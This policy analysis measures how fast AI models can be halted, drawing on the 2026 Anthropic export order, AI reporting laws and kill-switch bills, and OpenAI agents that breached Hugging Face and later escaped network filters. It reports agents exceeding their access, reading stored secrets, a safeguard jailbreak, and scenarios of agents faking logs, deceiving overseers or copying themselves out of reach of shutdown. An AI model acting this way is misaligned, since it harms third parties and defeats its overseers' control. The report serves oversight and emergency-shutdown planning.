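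These times record when people posted notices or saw a change, which may not be when the last server stopped answering. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Google and Microsoft, and the published accounts don't give separate times for those services. The companies' request logs could show when the last customer got an answer.

The reports also don't explain what took three and a half hours. Engineers may have needed only a few minutes to block the models. The rest of the time may have gone to lawyers reading the order, executives arguing with officials, or staff contacting the cloud companies. If lawyers caused most of the delay, better shutdown software would barely help. A drill could show which steps take the most time if the company recorded when it received the order, when it decided to comply, and when it blocked the first and last customers.

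### How long the government took to decide

The government acted about a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with officials on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned it during a scheduled call about something else, but a person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If the first account is right, officials were notified quickly by luck. Amazon had also told Anthropic promptly, though the day and hour Amazon discovered the jailbreak aren't public.

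The government moved quickly partly because it used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

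An essay in the Harvard Law Review points to earlier export rules suggesting that letting a foreigner use a model is not a "release" of its technology, and therefore not a deemed export. A developer that wanted to resist could have made that argument in court, and the government might then have lost far more time than it saved by skipping the review.

The one-day figure also depends on treating Amazon's warning as the first adequate evidence. Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which has no public date. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a British government tester who wrote on 9 June that his team had made a jailbreak within hours of getting access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks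 before the order, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Decision time could therefore be one day, three days or about two weeks. Anthropic would say that the government never had adequate evidence, so there is no point from which to measure decision time.

### Who checked that the models were off

No government agency or appointed inspector confirms in the public accounts that the models were off. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, but that verifies only the order. The AWS notice is evidence from a second company, but it reports Anthropic's request and does not include the time AWS finished carrying it out.

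The nearest thing to an independent check is AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a web page that tested Fable 5 every five minutes through Anthropic's own service and through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. It reported the model offline but showed only the latest result, so it doesn't give the time of the first failed request. A regulator that ran the same test and kept the results would know within minutes whether ordinary customers had lost access, but not whether anyone inside Anthropic was still using the model.

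### Eighteen days to undo

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The first relief came on 26 June, when a new letter let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*, explained that the letter also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, so undoing the halt took roughly a hundred times as long as carrying it out.

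During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

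Some of the delay probably came from having no agreed test for when the models could return. Anthropic says the industry had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Regulators could use such a scale to decide when to order a halt and when to end one.

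Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the cut-off, SiliconANGLE reports. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. Customers could still fall back on Anthropic's older models. The company later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Governments should also time restoration, because officials may hesitate longer before the next order if a false alarm takes weeks to reverse.

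### Was the order justified?

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the government said it feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and believed they had proof of a dangerous flaw. They also had Anthropic's own warnings about what Mythos could do in the wrong hands, and thought the company wasn't taking the problem seriously. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the limits.

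Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. In its later tests, less capable models found the same flaws. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that almost no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

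Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted, and the government has not published its own evaluation. Even if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the separate concern about Chinese access would remain.

### One willing company

Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening. The case therefore shows roughly how long one cooperative company, under one country's law, took to stop customers using two named models. It does not show how long stopping a training run would take, because the order, as reported, restricted who could receive the models and did not restrict training. The reported terms also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models internally, though whether they did is not reported. Access returned a day after the controls ended, so Anthropic had evidently kept the models ready to run.

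An order to several developers would probably take longer to carry out, because the halt would be complete only when the slowest one complied, and each would have a reason to wait for the others.

The case is only limited evidence of what would happen if a developer refused to comply. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 pm call, the company's suspension notice came 7 hours and 50 minutes after the first demand, even though there was no lawsuit or attempt to hide the models.

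## Reporting and shutdown deadlines in AI laws and bills

The Commerce Department relied on an export rule in June because no federal law gave officials a direct power to shut down an AI model. The AI laws that California, New York and the European Union had already passed set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to shut down models. A bill in Congress would add a shutdown power but sets no deadline for the model to stop.

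### What starts each reporting clock

| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers that risk | 24 hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
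| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, voluntary |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet this threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Developers send the ordinary report to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the 24-hour report to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police.

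Both deadlines depend on a narrow definition. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
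- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Three of the four require that harm has already happened, so a near miss usually starts no clock.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore controls when the 72 hours start, much as the nuclear notification treaty leaves each government to decide when it has had an accident. If a company took more than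 12 days after discovering an incident to make that determination, its report could reach New York on time but later than California's deadline.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. That is harder to postpone than a formal determination, since emails and logs can show who knew what, but the periods still start late if nobody has connected the harm to the model.

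All these deadlines are long compared with the 15 minutes that American nuclear plant staff usually get, but those staff work from an agreed list of emergencies, which AI developers lack.

The penalties for missing a deadline are also fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

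### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used over $100 million worth of computing power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains these time limits:

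| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The government issues rules requiring a shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| The government publishes voluntary shutdown standards | 180 days after enactment |
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue an order | None |
| The company carries out the order | None |
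| The company preserves the weights and records, notifies users and confirms compliance | "As soon as practicable" |
| The government verifies compliance | None |
| The company asks for reconsideration | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court for review | 60 days after the order |

The bill requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. This requirement has no time limit, so a company that needed two weeks to do these things could still meet it. The bill also doesn't require drills, so the first evidence of how long a shutdown takes could come from a real emergency.

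Officials could fill some of these gaps. The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which probably allows an order to set a deadline in hours. But a company that learns of its deadline only when the order arrives can't design its systems or schedule night shifts to meet it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the annual rules, could try to define the required capability as one that works within a stated time.

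The appeal clauses are better designed for speed. A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so it doesn't increase time-to-halt, and the company gets an answer within a week of the order. By comparison, the June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. However, if the request were refused, the order would stay in place, and the bill sets no date for reviewing it.

The fines give companies only a weak incentive to stop quickly. They run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. Because the bill sets fines by the whole day, a company that stops ten hours late may owe no more than one that stops an hour late. The maximum fine could be smaller than the revenue from keeping a very successful model online, since a model that earned over $7.3 billion a year would bring in more than $20 million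 a day. The government could also go to court, but that would take more time.

Another clause could weaken the fines further. Under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is sensible for a faulty form, but read literally, it could also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as engineers repaired it within that time. Homeland Security would surely argue for a narrower reading, but the drafters could settle the point by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

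The bill also affects decision time, because the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless the model had already done something on the list:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
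- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct
- concealed a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the July intrusion on Hugging Face and the June action against Anthropic. The bill's text doesn't fit either event very well. In June, officials were worried about a jailbreak and about who had access to the models, and the bill's list includes neither concern. The July incident began inside a structured test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging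 Face disclosed the intrusion, so the sponsors may not have had such a case in mind when they wrote the exclusion for structured tests.

### California's "immediate" shutdown

California has gone further than Congress in asking for proof that a shutdown would work, but it hasn't specified how fast a shutdown must be. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, ways to require a kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

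*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that the state published on 18 November. They would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an "immediate" shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Two observers with the same server logs could disagree about whether a shutdown was "immediate", just as they could about "as soon as practicable", though "immediate" sounds stricter.

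The kill switch described in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, so officials would have to ask first and wait for a refusal. In June, more than four hours passed between the reported telephone demand to Anthropic and the written order. A law could limit such delays by treating silence after a fixed time, say 30 minutes, as a refusal.

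The requirement that someone verify the protocols is the most promising part, because a verifier could insist on a timed demonstration, though the legislature would still have to add that to the text. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027. At the federal level, standards for companies' internal controls are due the same month under the voluntary White House Accord, and they could also include a shutdown time.

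### The July 2026 incident, dated

The intrusion on Hugging Face, by OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability, is the best-documented case for trying out these deadlines.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents write their first confirmed file to an outside platform |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
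| 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action in the intrusion on Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents were behind the intrusion |
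| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The times on 9 and 13 July come from Hugging Face's technical report, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The May date and the times on 19 July come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The detection date is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, puts detection "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July. Detection therefore took between two and a little over four days.

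The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run from the weekend of 11 July until OpenAI confirmed its role. The later timelines don't support the implication that OpenAI knew and kept quiet. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July for help revoking some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

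The delay was eleven days from the first action, seven from the last action, four from Hugging Face's disclosure and about one from OpenAI's alert on 19 July. Only the one-day interval resembles notification time. About ten days had passed before OpenAI understood what its own models had done, so a rule requiring faster notification would have shortened the delay very little.

OpenAI could have understood the danger sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that about a month before the 27 June alert, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If the 27 June alert was adequate evidence of danger, OpenAI had that evidence 12 days before the first recorded action of the July intrusion and 22 days before it stopped the runs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, though that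 is easier to see with hindsight.

OpenAI began the final stop of the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, and had fully blocked new ones by the 20th. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The company controlled the servers and needed no government order, so it probably spent most of that time working out what the alert meant.

### Which legal clocks would have started

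SB 53 was in force, but its 15-day reporting period probably never began. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the incident, or damage close to $1 billion, so only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could apply. That category excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI's test prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, so the company could argue that the exclusion covers what happened. A regulator could reply that the test wasn't designed to elicit an escape from OpenAI's controls, but would also have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Newsom's request in September to add loss-of-control incidents suggests that his office also thought the existing definition was too narrow.

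Suppose each rule had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Latest report | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 23 July | Not yet in effect |
| EU code of practice | 25 July | Whether it reaches a model used only inside the company |
| SB 53 | 4 August | Whether this was a critical safety incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 4 August | Only a bill, and excludes structured testing |

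The EU code fits the intrusion best, because it names serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale that month. The other, which OpenAI says drove most of the intrusion, was an internal research prototype. The European Commission also couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every date in the table. The statement wasn't a regulatory filing, but the company could have filed a report with regulators the same day. It would then have met every reporting deadline, even though its agents had intruded on another company for four and a half days and kept running for six more.

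If the 27 June alert counted as discovery, the California deadline would have been 12 July, when the intrusion was still going on. A report by then might have brought in outsiders in time to help. Which event starts the reporting period matters far more here than whether the period is 72 hours or 15 days.

Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion first, had no duty to report it under any of these rules, because they all apply to the model's developer. It told law enforcement anyway. SB 53 requires California to accept reports from the public. If a state official had received one on 16 July, the official could have asked every known frontier developer to check whether the agents were its own. There are so few of these developers that calling them would have taken an afternoon, and it might have led OpenAI to start its search up to three days earlier.

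Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. The law doesn't require these to include the time from discovery to report, but if they do, they will be the first official data on how quickly AI incidents are reported.

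### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

The tightest deadlines in this area are ones OpenAI set for itself after the incident. Its technical report describes monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

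Together the two limits allow about an hour from alarm to pause, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. On 27 June, staff kept the evaluation running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the system had rated the alert as severe, they would have needed proof that it was false to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

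OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for. Records of later alerts would be better evidence, especially how many minutes staff took to answer each one and how often they paused the work.

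## Defining and measuring time-to-halt

One such record covers an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, about a month after the company published its 30-minute targets. An agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and began sending questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI rated the alert as severe, its staff missed the 30-minute target by about two hours.

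A contact test like the IAEA's would have recorded a response time of three minutes that day. The incident seems to be the only stop of a training run for which times have been published. No developer appears to have published how long it takes to save and stop a large run in an orderly way, and there also seem to be no published figures for safely shutting down a whole AI data centre.

### What the clock measures

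Time-to-halt is not an established measure, so the definition below combines features of the cases already described. It uses a separate time for each step, as in 7-1-7, and a starting point that the people being tested can't postpone, as in the American nuclear drills.

The closest published idea seems to come from a software engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *the kill switch with a latency budget your incident never met* (2026), which calls the delay between an on-call engineer's keypress and the AI agent stopping "the number nobody measures". The post describes how a switch can take three minutes to work. The changed setting needs about 200 milliseconds to reach the control system and one to three seconds or more to reach copies in other regions, then must pass through further systems before the servers act on it. A government's order can take much longer than that to reach the person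 who presses the key. If three minutes were typical, the software would account for less than 2% of the time between the June order and Anthropic's announcement that its models were off.

Time-to-halt runs from the moment an order with an agreed proof of origin reaches the developer's registered contact point, so it includes the time spent checking the proof. If it ran only from when the developer was satisfied that the order was genuine, the developer would control the start, as developers do under New York's reporting law.

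To define the end, let A(t) be the amount of covered activity still running at time t after the order arrives. T95, the time to a 95% halt, is the earliest time after which

A(t) ≤ 0.05 × A(0)

for the rest of an agreed period, such as a week. T50 and T100 use 0.5 and 0 in place of 0.05. The activity has to stay down because large computer clusters often restart failed jobs automatically. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that large models run across data centres whose designers tried to avoid any single point of failure, which is good for customers and awkward for anyone trying to stop the model.

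Customer access, internal use and training need separate clocks.

| Activity | Unit to count | When it has fully stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Customer access | Accounts, including those that use cloud companies | The last account has received its last answer |
| Internal use | Sessions and agents running inside the company | The last one has received its last output |
| Training | Chips working on covered runs | The last chip has finished its last update to a model |

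Counting accounts is better than counting requests, because requests fall at night even when nobody has blocked the model. T50 mostly shows how fast the main switch works, while T100 shows how long the last site or customer took to stop. Some activity will never reach T100, such as the use of a model whose weights are public, and the result should then be recorded as "not reached".

The stops of 2026 fill in very little of this.

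| Event | What started the clock | Customer access | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | Written order | About 3½ to 4¾ hours | No published time | Outside the order |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Alert | Not involved | 5 hours 34 minutes until the stop began | No published time |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Alert | Not involved | No published time | About 2½ hours |

OpenAI's times include deciding what to do, since nobody had ordered it to stop, so the table can't show which company is faster.

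OpenAI probably has better data in its own logs. After the September incident, it paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The earlier pause lasted two weeks. If the company recorded when it decided on each pause and when the last affected job ended, it could calculate the first T100 for training across a whole developer.

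Those records would need a precise list of what the pause covered. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes a suspension of training, evaluations and the use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped, meaning nobody was running them at all. A model that still answered typed questions without using tools would fit TechSpot's description but not Carroll's.

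### From the order to the last chip

*Authenticating the order.* A criminal or a competitor could use a forged shutdown order against the developer, so the developer has to check that an order is genuine. Software can verify a digital signature in well under a second, and calling back a number agreed in advance takes a few minutes. Keeping the AI away from the channel that carries the order is harder. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out.

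*Reaching someone who can act* can take minutes inside one company with a duty rota, as it did on 20 September. It may take far longer across companies. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from a group that campaigns for such powers, says that a developer who notices a problem in another company's system could need hours, days or more to reach the right people and persuade them. A government order removes most of the persuading, but the government still needs the right phone number. The person who answers also needs permission to stop the work. OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return.

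Engineers can disconnect a model from its tools and the internet before they stop it running, which removes most of its ability to do harm elsewhere. They can then block customers' access, and must get any cloud companies that sell the model to do the same. A drill should record separately how long each company takes.

*Saving a training run.* Developers save copies of a run at intervals so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A copy holds the weights and the other numbers needed to resume, which together can be several times larger than the weights alone. If a copy is ten terabytes and the storage system writes 100 gigabytes a second, saving it takes 100 seconds. Even with no final save, the loss would be modest. If a run on 100,000 chips saves a copy every hour, a sudden stop wastes half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 chip-hours, which comes to $150,000 at an assumed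 price of $3 per chip-hour. Given these figures, a developer that asks for several hours to save its work should have to explain why.

The value of a final copy also depends on whether the developer resumes the run. OpenAI decided not to resume the run it stopped in September and plans to train a new model from scratch, so its last saved copy would be useful mainly to investigators. An order should therefore state whether the developer must save a final copy and who may use it.

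*Stopping the jobs.* Operators have to find every job the order covers and end it without letting the cluster restart it. OpenAI is building tools that let staff halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test. Such tools could make T100 much shorter if staff have labelled the jobs correctly. The September failure suggests that if a job is still running a minute or two after an automatic stop, the system should page someone to end it by hand.

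If a halt is carried out by cutting power, the clock should run until the chips stop, because backup generators can keep them running after the grid connection is cut. In a 2024 proposal described by Axios, the Center for a New American Security suggested chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If the authorisation expired every hour, a government could stop every such chip within an hour by refusing to renew it, even if the operator ignored the order. Existing versions would need much better protection against tampering.

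*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations that depend on AI to plan for a shutdown. Officials have little reason to delay a halt for a hospital that can switch to another model in ten minutes. They could give a short list of essential services a later deadline and report T100 both with and without those services. Otherwise a company could describe all its customers as essential and postpone the whole halt.

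### Who has the switch

The developer can't always carry out these steps. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's guide to kill switches, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that range from chips and buildings to software and communications networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the switch at that level. Owners at every level can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

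The right level of intervention depends on the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or an account may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once. Before issuing an order, officials have to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and who controls that measure. If they work this out only during an emergency, the delay counts as decision time, and the developer's time-to-halt will overstate the system's readiness.

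Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps. The first is detection, and the other five involve a growing number of people as the simpler measures fail.

| Action | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the system and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
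| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the host data centre | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are a poor fit or untested |
| Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent moves abroad |

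They give the example of a cyber-operations firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer may answer the government's call within a minute, but its excellent time-to-halt would be irrelevant because it has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Regulators should therefore measure how quickly the companies able to shut off the machines respond, including cloud companies and data centre operators, as well as the original developers.

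MIRI's emergency-shutdown list covers similar ground. Barnett and colleagues would have authorities do four things:

- trace a rogue AI to the hardware it is using, for example through its internet address
- slow its spread with identity checks at the services it might use, such as cloud providers and banks
- shut down the hardware
- give stock markets, power grids and supply chains fail-safes that limit the damage

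They call shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centres, but doubt it is feasible once a system has spread across personal computers. The list gives no times, and a technically easy stop can still be slow, as OpenAI's was in September.

### Seven hours to the training limit

A training limit gives one way to judge how much delay is too much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposed treaty in full. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

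Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second,

or about 1.4 × 10²³ an hour. A run that starts from nothing needs approval after about four minutes and reaches the prohibited level in just under seven hours. With 10,000 chips it would take nearly three days, and with 100,000 chips that were four times as fast, less than two hours.

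The limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which this cluster could perform in 28 hours. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A higher limit would allow proportionately more time.

Seven hours is also the wrong figure for a run that is already far above the limit. The same cluster would take about 29 days to complete a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so stopping that run seven hours late would add about 1% to its total. The treaty limit is useful for timing a halt when the concern is a new, secret or restarted run, but it gives little reason to hurry when a run is nearly complete.

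The same arithmetic shows why T95 isn't enough. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips keep running, they can train a new model past 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days. Or suppose that half the chips stop after ten minutes, another 45% after an hour and the last 5% after a day. Together they run for about 173,000 chip-hours after the order arrives, and the last 5% account for 120,000 of those, or 69%. A developer could truthfully report a T50 of ten minutes and a T95 of one hour, even though most of the forbidden computing would happen after that first hour.

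### Ten sites and the slowest one

A halt that covers several sites is only as fast as the last of them. If ten sites each meet the target 95% of the time, and one site's failure doesn't make another's more likely, all ten meet it with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Four in ten halts would miss the target even though every site had a good record. For all ten sites to stop on time in 95% of halts, each site would have to succeed 99.5% of the time. Drills alone won't establish that rate, because a site would need about 600 successes in a row to demonstrate it at the usual 95% confidence level.

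Sites that share software or a cloud provider may fail together. In the extreme case, where one fault disables every switch, all ten sites would stop in 95% of halts, compared with 60% if they failed independently, and none would stop in the other 5%. The shared system is preferable in an emergency where one site still running is as bad as ten. If the harm grows with the number of sites still running, separate systems may be safer, because they rarely all fail at once.

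The median and average times for sites to stop can be much shorter than the time the whole halt takes. If nine sites stop in 20 minutes and the tenth takes ten hours, the median is 20 minutes and the average is 78 minutes, but the halt takes ten hours. If the sites are the same size, T95 (the time until 95% of chips have stopped) is also ten hours, because the first nine sites hold only 90% of the chips. Regulators should publish the slowest site's time and spend most of their effort on that site, since speeding up the other nine wouldn't end the halt any sooner.

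### Working back from the harm

Unlike the 7-1-7 limits and the NRC's pass mark, a target for halting AI could start from the harm that each hour of delay does:

longest acceptable time-to-halt = acceptable harm ÷ harm per hour − detection time − decision time.

In OpenAI's July incident, agents read about 170 stored secrets an hour between the alert and the start of the stop. If they worked at a steady pace, which they may not have, a company that could tolerate losing 50 secrets would have to stop them within about 17 minutes of the alert. OpenAI's present targets allow an hour, enough time for the agents to read about 170.

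For a new training run, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP instead of an acceptable level of harm. If detection takes two hours and the decision takes three, the developer has slightly less than two hours to stop the run. If the decision takes a day, as it seems to have done in June, the cluster will have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time the order goes out, so the run will exceed the limit however short the time-to-halt target is.

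The time it takes to copy a model sets another physical limit on how long a halt can take, similar to the conversion times in nuclear safeguards. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second, and after that someone else may have a copy that the halt order can't reach. Colgan and colleagues likewise caution that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A developer could slow the connection to 100 megabits a second, so that the same copy would take 22 hours. This would probably be cheaper than guaranteeing that staff can always respond in 13 minutes.

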